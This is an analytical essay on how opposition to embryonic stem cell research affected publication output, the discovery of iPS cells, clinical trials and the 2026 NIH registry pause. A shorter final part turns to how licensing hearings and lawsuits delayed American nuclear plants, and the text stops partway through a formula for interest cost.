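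RNA interference is also an imperfect comparison. Löser and colleagues note that any competent molecular biology laboratory could take it up, whereas embryonic stem cells were scarce and hard to keep alive. Faster growth in RNA interference would not by itself bias Furman and colleagues' estimate, because they compared Americans with foreigners within each field. A bigger problem is that more of the early expertise in embryonic stem cells was abroad. Americans were the contact authors of 34 of the 51 founding papers on RNA interference but only five of the 16 on embryonic stem cells, and four of the others came from Israel. Foreign laboratories with cells and skilled staff might have gained on American ones under any American policy.

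Both methods support the conclusion that the rule did not push the United States out of the field. The country remained the largest producer throughout and had largely made up any early loss by about 2007. The evidence for an early delay is reasonably good, since Vakili and colleagues also saw a lag, but the size of the delay is uncertain. In absolute terms it was small. If the 14 experimental papers of 2003 were 40 percent fewer than there would have been without the rule, about nine were missing. But early papers can matter more than later ones because others build on them, and none of these studies measured whether the missing papers delayed later discoveries.

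The studies provide even less evidence about the loss to the world as a whole. Furman and colleagues found no significant change in worldwide embryonic stem cell research relative to RNA interference, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large fall or a large rise.

### New cell lines and new therapies

Research could slow only a little overall but much more in one kind of work. *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields* (Moon and Cho, 2014) sorted 993 papers from 1998 to 2008 by topic. The American share of the whole field rose from 22 to 31 percent. In derivation, the making of new lines, the American share fell from 25 percent in 1998–2001 to 14 percent in 2002–2005, then rose to 27 percent. Meanwhile, Americans increased their share of work on turning the cells into specialised tissue, which they could do with the older lines.

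This fits what one would expect, but the numbers of papers are very small. The three American shares represent two, five and 30 papers. Had Americans been as prominent in derivation in 2002–2005 as in the rest of the field, they would have had about 11 papers instead of five, so the loss was about six. We can learn almost nothing from the earlier share of 25 percent. The cause is also less clear than Moon and Cho suggest. The Dickey-Wicker amendment had already denied federal money to derivation, so the 2001 rule could discourage it only indirectly, by making new lines less useful to scientists with federal grants.

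*Public Research, Technology Licensing, and IP Commercialization* (Huang and Jong, 2014) looked for effects on companies developing treatments from living cells. American companies started 26 projects of this kind in 2002 but only ten in 2005, while the number started by foreign companies rose from five to 24. By 2006 American companies were again starting more than foreign ones. Of the projects begun between 2001 and 2003, 92 percent of the American ones eventually failed, compared with 85 percent of the foreign ones.

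The rule is unlikely to explain all of this. The projects covered cell therapies of every kind, and embryonic cells were a small part of stem cell research. The gap in failure rates also amounts to only about four of the 52 American projects. Huang and Jong plausibly suggest that investors and managers take cues from federal funding, but their data cannot separate that effect from other changes in the industry.

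### Countries with stricter laws

Some governments went further than withholding money. Vakili and colleagues classed ten countries as constrained and 34 as flexible, and treated the United States separately. The ten were classed as constrained mostly because they made work on embryonic stem cells illegal while allowing work on other kinds. The table gives shares of the world's papers, from 1999 to 2010 for stem cells and from 1998 to 2010 for RNA interference.

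| | Embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| All flexible countries | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| All constrained countries | 11% | 28% | 25% |
| Germany (constrained) | 4% | 8% | 7% |
| Japan (constrained) | 4% | 9% | 10% |
| Italy (constrained) | 1% | 4% | 2% |
| Israel (flexible) | 4% | 1% | 1% |
| China (flexible) | 6% | 11% | 13% |

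If the constrained countries had been as prominent in embryonic stem cells as in other stem cell research, they would have produced 28 of every 100 papers. They produced 11, a shortfall of 17 papers, or about 61 percent. This assumes that the world total would have stayed the same. If their missing papers would instead have added to the total, they would have needed about 35 papers alongside the other countries' 89 to reach a 28 percent share. The shortfall is then closer to 70 percent. Either figure is larger than Furman and colleagues' average for the United States, and it covers 12 years rather than two or three.

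German law forbade scientists to make new embryonic stem cell lines. They could import foreign lines only if these were made before a cut-off date, originally 1 January 2002, which legislators later moved to 1 May 2007, according to *Globalization of Stem Cell Science*. Oliver Brüstle, a stem cell researcher in Bonn, said in Russo's *Follow the Money* (2005) that permits and paperwork took up much of his time, that the rules made joint projects with foreigners difficult, and that he thought daily about leaving. All the German work that Löser and colleagues found up to 2008 used lines from Wisconsin.

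Italy was stricter. Furman and colleagues list it with Austria and Ireland as a country that allowed neither making stem cell lines nor research on existing ones. Italian institutions nevertheless account for about 1 percent of the papers, so some research must have been possible in practice, if only with foreign laboratories.

The American rule also allowed old lines and excluded new ones, but it applied only to federal money. A scientist in Boston who wanted to use a new line could ask a donor for funding, and a scientist in a state that restricted the research could move to one that didn't. German law applied whoever was paying, so a scientist who wanted to escape it had to leave the country. That is a good reason to expect a legal restriction to have a larger and longer-lasting effect than a funding rule.

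Factors other than policy probably contributed to the gap. Embryonic stem cell research had barely begun when these policies took shape, so nobody can compare the countries before and after. Israel, Singapore, Australia and Britain had some of the field's founding laboratories, which would have helped them under any law. Brüstle attributed the German rules to religious views, the memory of eugenics and a suspicion of new technology. These attitudes might have kept students and funders away from the research even if it had been legal. China had flexible rules, but its share of embryonic stem cell papers was only about half its share of other stem cell papers.

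Two further objections carry less weight. Strict laws may have inflated the 28 percent by driving scientists into adult stem cells, but that would not explain why the constrained countries also wrote 25 percent of the RNA interference papers. The classification is also debatable, since Moon and Cho count Japan as permissive, but without Japan the constrained countries still wrote only 7 percent of embryonic stem cell papers, against 19 percent of the others. German output also grew between 2007 and 2011 despite the country's strict law, according to Löser and colleagues.

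### California and the other states

The most expensive response to the federal rule came from California. In November 2004 its voters passed Proposition 71, which authorised the state to borrow $3 billion and spend it on stem cell research over ten years. With interest, this would cost about $6 billion. According to Russo, Irving Weissman of Stanford and two Hollywood producers whose child had diabetes helped to start the effort, and Robert Klein, another parent of a diabetic child, led the campaign. A new agency, the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM), would award the money, which could pay for new stem cell lines, including lines from cloned embryos.

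Other states feared losing their scientists. Connecticut approved $100 million, and New Jersey approved $150 million for a research institute. Daniel Perry, who ran a coalition of patients' groups and universities, told Russo that state politicians had stopped arguing about when life begins and were arguing about jobs. Opponents had won in Washington on moral grounds, but in the states they also had to answer an economic argument. Some states still passed restrictions, but Furman and colleagues note that these states were generally not strong in this kind of biology.

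In 2007 the states provided about $250 million for embryonic stem cell research, according to Vakili and colleagues. That was nearly three times what the NIH spent on it in 2008, which lends some support to the contrarian claim that the federal limits increased total funding. According to a Georgia Tech release, states were paying for most of the country's research on these cells. Levine said in the release that the state programmes had drawn many scientists into the field, though he wondered whether some had described their existing work as stem cell research to qualify.

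State money cannot explain the first part of the recovery. Lawsuits held up California's programme, and New Jersey, the first state to fund research projects, did so only in December 2005, when American output had already been recovering for more than a year. The state programmes had their effect later, mainly on where the research happened. Vakili and colleagues found that publication in funding and non-funding states followed similar paths until about 2007. Output then climbed steeply in the states that had started funding early, including California, Massachusetts and New Jersey, and declined in those that never did. California ended up with 30 percent of the American papers and Massachusetts with 12 percent. Both were already strong in biology, so state funding was not the only reason.

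Californian scientists were free to use other embryonic stem cell lines, but most still used those that had been eligible for federal money under Bush. *Power-Laws and the Use of Pluripotent Stem Cell Lines* examined 185 embryonic stem cell studies that CIRM helped to fund between 2008 and 2011. Of these, 171, or 92 percent, used the eligible lines, and 143 used no others. Many of the projects also had NIH grants, but of the 75 that did not, 63 still used at least one of the eligible lines. Laboratories in Britain and Canada, where the rules were permissive, also relied heavily on the Wisconsin lines. Scientists seem to have preferred cells that others had already studied thoroughly. If so, critics may have overestimated how much research the shortage of approved lines held back, and underestimated the effect of the uncertainty and the bookkeeping.

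### Partners and rivals abroad

American scientists also continued the work through colleagues in other countries. Vakili and colleagues found foreign co-authors on almost 30 percent of American embryonic stem cell papers. Between 2002 and 2010, Americans worked with scientists in flexible countries 3.9 times as often as with those in constrained ones. The ratio in the comparison fields was 1.5. Foreign co-authorship was most common in derivation, where Moon and Cho found it on 26 of 37 American papers. Of the five American derivation papers from 2002 to 2005, only one had no foreign co-author.

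These partnerships make the recovery harder to measure. Vakili and colleagues credited a paper to every country whose scientists co-wrote it, so the American share could include experiments done in Israel or Britain. Some of the apparent American recovery is therefore research that moved abroad.

Governments and scientists in other countries saw an opportunity. According to Vakili and colleagues, researchers in China, India and Brazil told the scholar Dominique McMahon that American reluctance gave them a real chance to make a difference in the field. Singapore allowed research on surplus embryos and funded it with public money. Britain even let scientists create embryos for research, under a licence and with yearly inspections. China and Britain each increased their share of derivation papers by about 17 percentage points in 2002–2005, and both lost some of that gain afterwards. So few papers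 were published that the increase amounted to only about half a dozen papers for each country.

The South Korean scientist Hwang Woo-Suk fraudulently claimed to have used cloning to make stem cell lines matched to individual patients. According to Moon and Cho, the news alarmed American scientists about the restrictions at home before the fraud was discovered.

After Proposition 71, scientists outside the United States also worried about losing colleagues. Austin Smith in Edinburgh and Alan Trounson in Australia both told Russo that they expected California to attract their researchers. Germany contributed to a European Union research budget that paid for stem cell work in more liberal countries, so German taxpayers helped to fund research that would have been illegal in Germany.

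Worldwide, scientists kept making new human embryonic stem cell lines at a growing pace. At the end of 2005, 414 lines were publicly known. By November 2009, Löser and colleagues could find at least 1,071, made at 87 institutions in 24 countries.

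## Induced pluripotent stem cells as a partial way round the dispute

While other laboratories were deriving hundreds of new embryonic stem cell lines, Shinya Yamanaka and Kazutoshi Takahashi of Kyoto University found a way to make very similar cells without an embryo. In 2006 they reported that adding four genes to ordinary mouse cells made them pluripotent, and a year later they did the same with human skin cells. These induced pluripotent stem cells, or iPS cells, gave researchers a way round the dispute over embryos, and people soon began to argue about whether opponents of embryo research deserved some of the credit.

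### From 24 genes to four

Almost every cell in the body carries the same genes, and a skin cell differs from a nerve cell mainly in which genes it uses. John Gurdon's frog experiments in 1962 and the cloning of Dolly the sheep in 1996 showed that an egg could reset a specialised cell's nucleus, allowing that nucleus to direct the growth of a whole animal. In 2001 and 2005 other groups reset ordinary cells by fusing them with embryonic stem cells. Eggs and embryonic stem cells evidently contained something that could reset other cells, but nobody knew what it was.

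Yamanaka guessed that the genes that keep embryonic stem cells pluripotent could also make other cells pluripotent. He and Takahashi picked 24 candidates and used viruses to insert them into the chromosomes of mouse cells. To spot the rare cell that changed, they used cells in which a gene for resistance to an antibiotic would switch on together with Fbx15, a gene active in embryonic stem cells. Only cells that had moved towards the embryonic state would survive the antibiotic.

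Adding one gene at a time produced no surviving cells, according to *Induced Pluripotent Stem Cell Experiments by Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka*. Then Takahashi added all 24 at once, and 22 colonies grew. Testing every possible group of four genes would have taken 10,626 experiments, so Takahashi and Yamanaka worked by elimination. They left out one gene at a time, and if no colonies appeared, they knew the missing gene mattered. This reduced the list to ten genes, and further elimination reduced it to four: Oct3/4, Sox2, Klf4 and c-Myc.

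Surviving an antibiotic does not prove that a cell is pluripotent, so Takahashi and Yamanaka injected the cells into mice with weak immune systems, where they grew into tumours containing nerve, muscle, cartilage and other tissues. They also put cells into mouse blastocysts, where the cells contributed to all three of the layers that form an embryo's organs.

In *Induction of Pluripotent Stem Cells from Adult Human Fibroblasts by Defined Factors*, published in 2007, Takahashi, Tanabe and colleagues started with skin cells from the face of a 36-year-old woman. The virus they used to carry genes into the cells at first entered fewer than 20 percent of them. The team raised this to 60 percent by giving the cells a mouse protein to which the virus attaches. About 25 days after they added the four genes, flat colonies appeared that looked like embryonic stem cells, about ten for every 50,000 skin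 cells. The new cells kept dividing for at least four months, and the team turned some into nerve cells and others into clumps of beating heart muscle.

James Thomson's group in Wisconsin, which had derived the first human embryonic lines, reported its own human iPS cells at the same time. Its recipe shared only two genes with Yamanaka's. According to *Patient-Specific Pluripotent Stem Cells in Neurological Diseases*, the group used Nanog and Lin28 in place of Klf4 and c-Myc.

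### What the discovery owed to embryonic cells

The list of 24 genes and the conditions for growing the new cells both came out of work on embryonic stem cells. *Induction of pluripotent stem cells from mouse embryonic and adult fibroblast cultures* (Takahashi and Yamanaka, 2006) reports in its summary that the four genes worked under the culture conditions for embryonic stem cells. Culture conditions mattered even more with human cells. The team used a nutrient medium developed for primate embryonic stem cells, and when they kept the human cells under the conditions for mouse stem cells instead, the same four genes failed. A scientist who had guessed the right genes but knew nothing about growing human embryonic stem cells could easily have concluded that the method did not work with human cells.

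Takahashi and colleagues also used embryonic stem cells as their standard of comparison. They checked their iPS cells against H9, one of Thomson's original lines, and made nerve and heart cells using methods others had developed for embryonic cells. Of the 32,266 genes whose activity they measured, 5,107 differed more than fivefold between the iPS cells and the skin cells they came from, while 1,267 differed that much between the iPS cells and embryonic stem cells. The team called the two kinds of stem cell similar but not identical, and said that only further studies could show whether iPS cells could replace embryonic ones in medicine.

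However, much of this debt was to research on mouse cells. Biologists had isolated mouse embryonic stem cells in 1981, and *Induced pluripotent stem cells (iPSCs)*, a 2024 review, describes those cells as a reference point for the later reprogramming experiments. The religious campaign was about human embryos, whereas the whole search for the four genes used mouse cells. Human embryonic cells became important in the second stage, but a few old lines were enough, including H9, which Bush's 2001 rule allowed federal grantees to use. A worldwide ban on human embryonic stem cell research in 1998 would probably have delayed human iPS cells, but it is harder to see how a shortage of newer lines delayed them.

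### Did opposition cause the discovery?

The best evidence that it did comes from Yamanaka. He told the New York Times about looking through a microscope at an embryo in a friend's fertility clinic and realising that "there was such a small difference between it and my daughters". He decided that scientists could not keep destroying embryos and that there must be another way. Doerflinger (2007), in *Time to Reprogram the Stem Cell Debate*, retold the story for the Catholic bishops within weeks of the results in human cells. An article carried by the Center for Genetics and Society when Yamanaka won the Nobel Prize in 2012 called his research "a moral project" and pointed out that his team had put ethics ahead of technical reasons. The 2007 paper does list "ethical controversies" first among the obstacles to using embryonic cells, followed by the difficulty of making cells that match a particular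 patient.

Yamanaka gave a fuller account in Scientific American's *Turning Back the Cellular Clock* (2008). The embryos had moved him, but he stressed that he was not against using embryonic cells "to save patients". He also wanted to avoid rejection by a patient's immune system, which may attack tissue grown from someone else's embryo but should accept tissue grown from the patient's own skin. After Thomson's success in 1998, many laboratories were trying to turn embryonic stem cells into specialised tissue. Yamanaka thought this work too competitive for his small group, so he decided to do the opposite and make stem cells out of something else.

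Japan's rules may also have influenced Yamanaka. They permitted research on human embryonic stem cells, but scientists could spend up to a year on paperwork before they got any. The only such cells derived from Japanese embryos were in a room about ten metres below his office, and he had never had permission to enter that room. He therefore had an obvious reason to look for a substitute, and the rules did not stop him from looking for one in mice.

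But working in Japan nearly ended his research too. He had come home from a well-funded institute in San Francisco to little money, few good colleagues and almost 1,000 mice that he had to look after himself, and he was ready to go back to surgery. He told Scientific American that he kept going because of an invitation to run a laboratory in Nara and because of Thomson's work on human embryonic stem cells, which the opponents condemned.

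Charles Krauthammer, a columnist who had spent five years on Bush's bioethics council, made the political case for crediting the opposition. In a column that The Irish Times ran in 2007, he wrote that a president attacked for a moral stance had rarely been "so thoroughly vindicated". Krauthammer would have allowed research on surplus embryos from fertility clinics, so he did not think Bush had necessarily drawn the line in the right place. But he argued that Bush had forced the country to face its moral unease, and that this unease had helped lead Thomson and others to an alternative. He quoted Thomson as saying that anyone not made "at least a little bit uncomfortable" by embryonic stem cell research had not thought about it enough. He also mentioned that the council had recommended supporting attempts to turn adult cells back into stem cells.

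Thomson rejected the compliment in *Bush still standing in way of vital stem cell research*, a newspaper article he wrote with Alan Leshner, the executive publisher of the journal *Science*. They wrote that scientists had made the breakthrough "despite political restrictions" and that both teams had depended entirely on earlier embryonic stem cell research. Thomson had also said that the controversy "set the field back four or five years", as the columnist Ellen Goodman reported in Truthdig's *Bush's 'Stem Cell Victory'*. Goodman added that the administration had backed a different source, the stem cells that already exist in adult tissue.

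The publication record does not support a figure as high as four or five years. The yearly shortfalls that Furman and colleagues estimated for 2001 to 2007 add up to between one and three years' worth of missing American work, depending on the comparison group, and the rule did not bind laboratories abroad. Thomson may have been thinking of scientists who never entered the field, whose absence is hard to measure, but he was giving an impression and was an interested party.

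The case for crediting Bush's policy in particular is weak. Yamanaka worked in Nara and then Kyoto, where a restriction on American federal grants had little influence. Doerflinger pointed out that Bush had signed an order to support this kind of research, but Bush signed it in June 2007, a year after Yamanaka presented his mouse results and five months before the human papers came out.

It is more plausible that the wider controversy helped, because it made a substitute for embryonic cells more valuable, and Yamanaka had that in mind. Yet if nobody had objected to embryo research, immune rejection and the crowded field would still have given him reasons to look for a substitute, and he would still have had the example of Dolly. Thomson's success with a partly different recipe suggests that someone else would have made the discovery fairly soon, although the mouse results had been public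 for more than a year by then and must have encouraged everyone. The opposition may have brought the discovery forward a little by steering one very able scientist towards it. Nobody has shown that it did more, and any gain has to be weighed against the early slump in American work on embryonic cells.

### Getting the new cells into patients

The news led many scientists to switch to iPS cells, and by late 2009 they had published about 300 papers on the subject. The starting cells were cheap, and the restrictions on embryos did not apply. Researchers could also do things that had been very difficult with embryonic cells, such as growing nerve cells from someone with an inherited brain disease and testing drugs on those cells.

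Treating patients with iPS cells took longer. Each of the first human cell lines had more than 20 viral insertions in its chromosomes, any of which might damage a gene. One of the four added genes, c-Myc, can also cause cancer. About a fifth of the mice that came from early iPS cells developed tumours. In a later experiment reported by Scientific American, six of 37 mice died of tumours when the cells were made with c-Myc, and none of 26 died when they were made without it. Researchers then learned to deliver the genes with safer viruses or with loops of DNA.

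The first patient was a Japanese woman in her seventies with macular degeneration, a disease that destroys central vision. In September 2014 surgeons implanted a sheet of retinal cells grown from her own skin. Masayo Takahashi, who led the trial, had been developing a similar treatment from embryonic cells but switched when she read about Yamanaka's method. She said the implant stopped the disease from getting worse. But when the team prepared cells for a second patient, they found two small genetic changes in them and put the trial on hold. Treating one person had taken a year and cost about $1 million.

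Yamanaka concluded that future treatments should mostly use banked cells from donors. This is much cheaper than making cells from each patient, but it loses part of the appeal iPS cells had for doctors, because tissue grown from a donor's skin cells can be rejected just as tissue from an embryo can. A bank can reduce that risk by stocking cells that match many people. Donor iPS cells also keep their ethical advantage, since making them doesn't require destroying embryos.

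### Trials of both kinds of cell

Kirkeby, Main and Carpenter (2025), in *Pluripotent stem-cell-derived therapies in clinical trial*, found that by December 2024 regulators had approved 116 clinical trials of 83 products made from human pluripotent stem cells, embryonic or induced, and more than 1,200 patients had received them. They contacted the sponsor of each trial to check its status and left out trials they could not verify, according to reNEW's *Clinical trials using human pluripotent stem cells worldwide* (2025). Reportedly, none of the patients had developed a tumour from the cells.

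An earlier survey, *Pluripotent Stem Cells in Clinical Setting* (Ilic and Ogilvie, 2022), counted 90 registered trials of embryonic and iPS cells in 13 countries by the end of 2021. More of the trials used embryonic cells, but the iPS trials had nearly twice as many registered participants, 1,942 in all. One American company, Fate Therapeutics, accounted for 1,587 of them with its cancer treatments. These figures were largely planned enrolment, since the 90 trials together listed more than 3,000 participants, far more than had received any cells three years later.

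In *Public Comment*, written for the anti-abortion Charlotte Lozier Institute, Louttit (2026) cites the review by Kirkeby and colleagues as showing that trials of embryonic cells have tapered off while trials of iPS cells have grown since 2019. Counts of the iPS trials vary with the method. *A comprehensive analysis of induced pluripotent stem cell (iPSC) production and applications* (2025) searched a single registry and found 39 treatment trials that mentioned iPS cells, but only 20 of them used the cells.

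Parkinson's disease is the best place to see the two kinds of cell side by side. Patients lose the brain cells that make dopamine, a chemical needed for smooth movement, and surgeons try to replace them. *Parkinson's Disease Cell Transplantation Therapy*, a 2026 review, lists five leading trials:

| Trial | Place | Source of the cells | Began | Drugs to prevent rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto | Japan | Donor's iPS cells | 2018 | Yes |
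| exPDite | United States and Canada | Embryonic | 2021 | Yes |
| STEM-PD | Sweden and Britain | Embryonic | 2022 | Yes |
| S.Biomedics | South Korea | Embryonic | 2023 | Yes |
| ASPIRO | United States | Patient's own iPS cells | 2024 | No |

Only ASPIRO has the advantage that Yamanaka originally hoped for. The first results were encouraging for both kinds of cell, as the transplants appeared safe and some patients may have improved. But the studies are tiny. *Clinical trial highlights* (2025) gives 12, eight and 12 participants for the three embryonic trials in the table. None of the five trials compares embryonic cells with iPS cells, so we cannot tell from them which make the better treatment.

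Embryonic cells are further ahead in some diseases. The International Society for Stem Cell Research lists Phase III trials for Parkinson's disease, type 1 diabetes and a drug-resistant form of epilepsy. These are the large studies that usually come just before a company asks for approval. The epilepsy trial was still due to begin in spring 2026, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause*. Masayo Takahashi could switch cell types easily because she had not yet treated anyone, but a company in Phase III that switched would have to make a new product and repeat much of its testing.

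Yet iPS cells reached the market first. In early 2026 Japan gave conditional approval to two treatments, which *Induced Pluripotent Stem Cells in Non-Model Species* describes as the world's first made from these cells. ReHeart is a sheet of heart muscle cells for people with heart failure, and Amchepry supplies dopamine cells for Parkinson's disease. Both were approved after trials with fewer than ten patients each and no comparison group. Japan's system lets a company sell such a treatment while it collects further evidence that it works. The approvals are therefore better evidence about Japanese regulation than about whether iPS cells are medically better than embryonic ones.

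American government spending also suggests that scientists added iPS cells to their work without giving up embryonic stem cells. The NIH spent more than $1.2 billion on human embryonic stem cell research from 2021 to 2024, or about $300 million a year. In 2008, just after the discovery of human iPS cells, it spent $88 million.

### The bypass as an argument for new limits

In December 2007, BioEdge's *Two-track research needed, say stem cell scientists* reported early fears among scientists that money for embryonic work would wither away now that iPS cells offered a substitute. It quoted a *Nature* editorial that called this "exactly the wrong time" to constrain embryonic research. Doerflinger argued that iPS cells would do anything useful that embryonic cells could do, at least as well. The fears proved premature, because Obama widened the funding in 2009, but any later administration could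 still use Doerflinger's argument.

On 23 January 2026, under the second Trump administration, the NIH stopped reviewing new embryonic stem cell lines for its registry, which lists the lines federal grantees may use. Grantees could keep using the 503 lines already on it. In its notice, the NIH (2026) said that scientists were submitting fewer lines, that it had last approved one in December 2023, and that its support for iPS research was rising while its support for embryonic research had levelled off since 2019. It also asked the public where newer methods could replace embryonic cells. In an NIH (2026) press release, Deputy Health Secretary Jim O'Neill said that Americans "deserve better alternatives to human embryonic stem cells".

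The pause is a milder version of Bush's rule. It again restricts federal money to lines that exist by a certain date, but there are now 503 of them, compared with the 21 that Bush's grantees could eventually obtain. Few scientists were asking for new lines, and even Californians with state money had mostly preferred old ones, so the pause alone probably prevents little research in the short run.

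Opponents of embryo research asked for much more. Senator Charles Grassley (2026) and 22 other Republicans in Congress urged the NIH to close the registry and stop all funding for research on embryonic cells. One of them was Roger Wicker, now a senator, whose name is on the 1996 amendment. They retold Yamanaka's story about the embryo and his daughters but left out his remark about saving patients. The National Catholic Bioethics Center (2026) and three other Catholic organisations also asked for an end to the funding.

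Both groups argued that embryonic cells had achieved little in more than 25 years, and the members of Congress noted that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, had approved no treatment made from them. That is true, but the FDA had approved none made from iPS cells either. Louttit, who takes the same side, writes that adult stem cells are the only kind used in any FDA-approved stem cell therapy. In their letters, both groups avoid this problem by counting adult cells and iPS cells together as the ethical alternative. Most of the successes they describe come from adult cells, mainly through bone marrow transplants, which have helped more than two million people but don't help a scientist who needs a cell that can become any tissue. The Catholic organisations also wrote that nobody had been cured with embryonic cells "until recently", and cited a report about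 a man with type 1 diabetes who may have been the first.

Louttit makes a more careful case, quoting the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, who in 2001 did not regard an early embryo as a human life but said he would gladly get equally flexible cells another way, even if it took much more time and money, to avoid offending people who did. Louttit argues that scientists now have that other way. On this reasoning, someone who thinks embryo research is permissible can still agree that the government should fund the alternative, if it is good enough.

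He also warns of a public health crisis if patients refuse treatments on moral grounds, as some Americans refused covid vaccines because of their links to cells from aborted fetuses. The comparison is weak because people who refuse a vaccine can infect others, while patients who refuse a treatment for Parkinson's disease harm nobody else. Those patients may also soon be able to choose a treatment made from iPS cells.

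ISSCR denied that iPS cells were a good enough alternative. It called embryonic cells the "gold standard" by which scientists judge whether iPS cells are fully pluripotent, and said that cutting support could derail trials already under way. This is a strong argument for continuing to fund work on the existing lines, but a weaker one for adding new lines, since a standard of comparison is more useful if it stays the same. ISSCR argued more vaguely that new lines might fill gaps left by the current ones. *FASEB Comments on NIH RFI on hESC Utility* (Randolph, 2026) reported that the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology, which represents more than 100,000 researchers, also asked the NIH to lift the pause.

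According to Progress Educational Trust, ISSCR also argued that new restrictions "would not prevent a single human embryo from being destroyed", because federal money already cannot pay for deriving lines. This is true of the 503 existing lines, whose embryos have already been destroyed, but it is too strong a claim about future lines. Federal funding for research on new lines gives private laboratories an incentive to derive them, which Bush's cut-off date was meant to remove. Still, so few new lines are becoming available that the number of embryos affected is probably small, and opponents who want to end the funding rely mainly on the principle that taxpayers should have no part in the research.

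The NIH stopped taking comments on 24 April 2026. By early December it had apparently not announced a decision about the registry or about funding for the lines already on it.

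## How opponents delayed American nuclear plants through hearings, courts and regulators

Opponents of embryo research slowed it mainly by persuading the federal government to withhold money. That method was of little use against nuclear power, because from the mid-1960s electricity companies paid for the reactors they ordered. But a company needed federal permission to build or run a reactor, and the law gave the public a chance to object before the government granted it.

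The lead time of an American nuclear plant, from planning to commercial operation, rose from an estimated six or seven years in the late 1960s to ten or eleven a decade later, according to *Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction* (Ehrlich, 1979), a study by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses policy for Congress. People still disagree about how much of the increase opponents caused.

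### Two licences and two chances to object

In the early 1970s, a company that wanted to build a reactor spent a year or more choosing a site and a manufacturer and preparing its application for a construction permit. The application went to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, until a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), took over regulation in 1975. The regulator's staff asked the company several hundred questions about the design's safety, and an independent committee of 15 nuclear experts also reviewed the design. The staff also considered the plant's effects on the environment, whether the region needed the electricity and whether the company could afford to finish building it.

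A three-member board then held a public hearing. Neighbours, environmental groups and state governments could ask to join the case as intervenors, and those admitted could demand documents and cross-examine witnesses. The board could grant the permit, refuse it, or let the company prepare the site while the safety review continued. Anyone who lost could go to an appeal board, then to the commissioners and finally to the courts. States also ran their own reviews of most matters other than radiation, so a state could hold up a plant that the federal regulator had approved.

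The permit let the company start building, although engineers had usually completed only about a third of the design. They designed the rest during construction, and the regulator checked it as they went. When the plant was nearly finished and the company had spent most of its money, it applied for an operating licence, and opponents could request a second hearing.

Opponents had almost no chance of getting a licence refused outright. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, examined the records of American licensing cases and found no rejected applications. When a case ended without a licence, the company had withdrawn its application. Intervenors could more realistically hope for an extra test, a design change or, occasionally, a different site. The Hope Creek reactor was built at a different site after a contested review found that too many people lived near the original one.

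Fighting a construction permit properly also cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Linda Cohen's *Innovation and Atomic Energy* (1979). The Carolina Environmental Study Group submitted 223 issues against one plant, and the board agreed to consider about a dozen of them. In another case the group had no lawyer and asked the board to accept a set of journal articles on radiation. The rules of evidence did not allow this, so the group could not present any of the information it had collected.

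Boards also refused to hear challenges to the regulator's general rules. An intervenor could argue that a plant would exceed the limit on radioactive releases, but anyone who thought the limit was too high had to contest it in a separate rulemaking or in court. Opponents had their largest successes in those rulemakings and court cases.

### Calvert Cliffs and rules that kept changing

A new law, the National Environmental Policy Act, required federal agencies to examine the environmental effects of their decisions. The AEC interpreted this narrowly, assessing only radiation and relying on the companies and other agencies for the rest. Local opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland sued, and in July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC had to prepare its own statement covering all of a plant's environmental effects. The AEC did not appeal. Its new chairman, James Schlesinger,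 told nuclear companies not to expect the agency to fight their political battles.

The ruling covered every plant that was operating, under construction or waiting for a permit, and a large backlog built up. Benson calculates that construction permit reviews averaged 14 months if they ended before the ruling, 40 months if they were under way at the time, and 33 months if the company applied afterwards. The AEC still issued 14 construction permits in 1972, according to Ehrlich's figures, so an account Benson quotes, in which licensing "came to a standstill for 18 months", is too strong. Reviews had been getting longer since the late 1960s, so the ruling cannot explain the whole increase. The Calvert Cliffs reactors eventually received their operating licences.

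A lawsuit against one plant could also delay plants that nobody had opposed. In August 1976, after a court found fault with how the NRC had addressed nuclear waste and fuel reprocessing, the agency stopped issuing permits for three months. The halt affected the Hartsville plant, whose application no private group had contested. The Supreme Court overturned the ruling in 1978, more than a year after the halt had ended.

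Safety rules also changed while companies were building plants. In January 1972, after criticism from the Union of Concerned Scientists, the AEC opened hearings on emergency core cooling systems, which keep a reactor from overheating in an accident. An alliance of 60 groups took part in the hearings, which lasted about 18 months and produced more than 20,000 pages of testimony. The AEC then applied its new standards to plants that already had licences. Consolidated Edison closed its Indian Point 1 reactor rather than install an expensive cooling system.

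Cohen counts only one other major change the regulator had imposed on existing plants by 1978, a set of fire rules that cost about $1 million per reactor. Changes to proposed designs were much more common, and every application that won a construction permit had required some. Benson also counted the guides that the regulator's staff wrote to explain what they expected of a design. The staff issued 36 new guides in 1973 and revised 30 in 1978. Many probably explained old rules, so the count exaggerates how much the requirements changed, but engineers who still had two-thirds of a plant to design had to read them all.

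### Seabrook and Shoreham

The NRC issued a construction permit for a plant at Seabrook, New Hampshire, in 1976. The Clamshell Alliance organised large protests, which became a model for later movements, according to *Firm Behavior and the Evolution of Activism* (Piazza and Perretti, 2019). Ehrlich reports that Seabrook lost its permit after a state court found the plant's environmental effects unacceptable. Builders eventually completed the first reactor in 1986, but it did not start operating until 1990. The company abandoned the second reactor for economic reasons.

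Piazza and Perretti describe Seabrook as a defeat for the activists because they failed to stop the plant, but it was still a considerable slowdown. New Hampshire got only one of the two planned reactors, and it sat idle for about four years after it was finished.

Opponents of the Shoreham plant on Long Island concentrated on its operating licence. Suffolk County and the state of New York argued that nobody could evacuate Long Island in an emergency. Several state governments tried to block operating licences in the 1980s by refusing to cooperate on emergency planning. The tactic was powerful because opponents did not have to find anything wrong with the reactor. Shoreham eventually received a licence but never opened commercially.

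Few plants faced a county opponent like Suffolk County. Benson found no documents from county governments in 78 percent of operating licence cases. State governments took part more often and were most active in the cases of Shoreham, Seabrook and the two reactors at Diablo Canyon in California.

### How a delay becomes a cost

A company borrows money as it builds and owes interest on it until the plant can earn something. Suppose it spends a sum C evenly over T years at an interest rate r. It spends C/T each year, and each dollar spent at time t has grown to e^(r(T − t)) dollars by the time the plant is complete. Adding up all the dollars gives

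cost at completion = C(e^(rT) − 1)/(rT)

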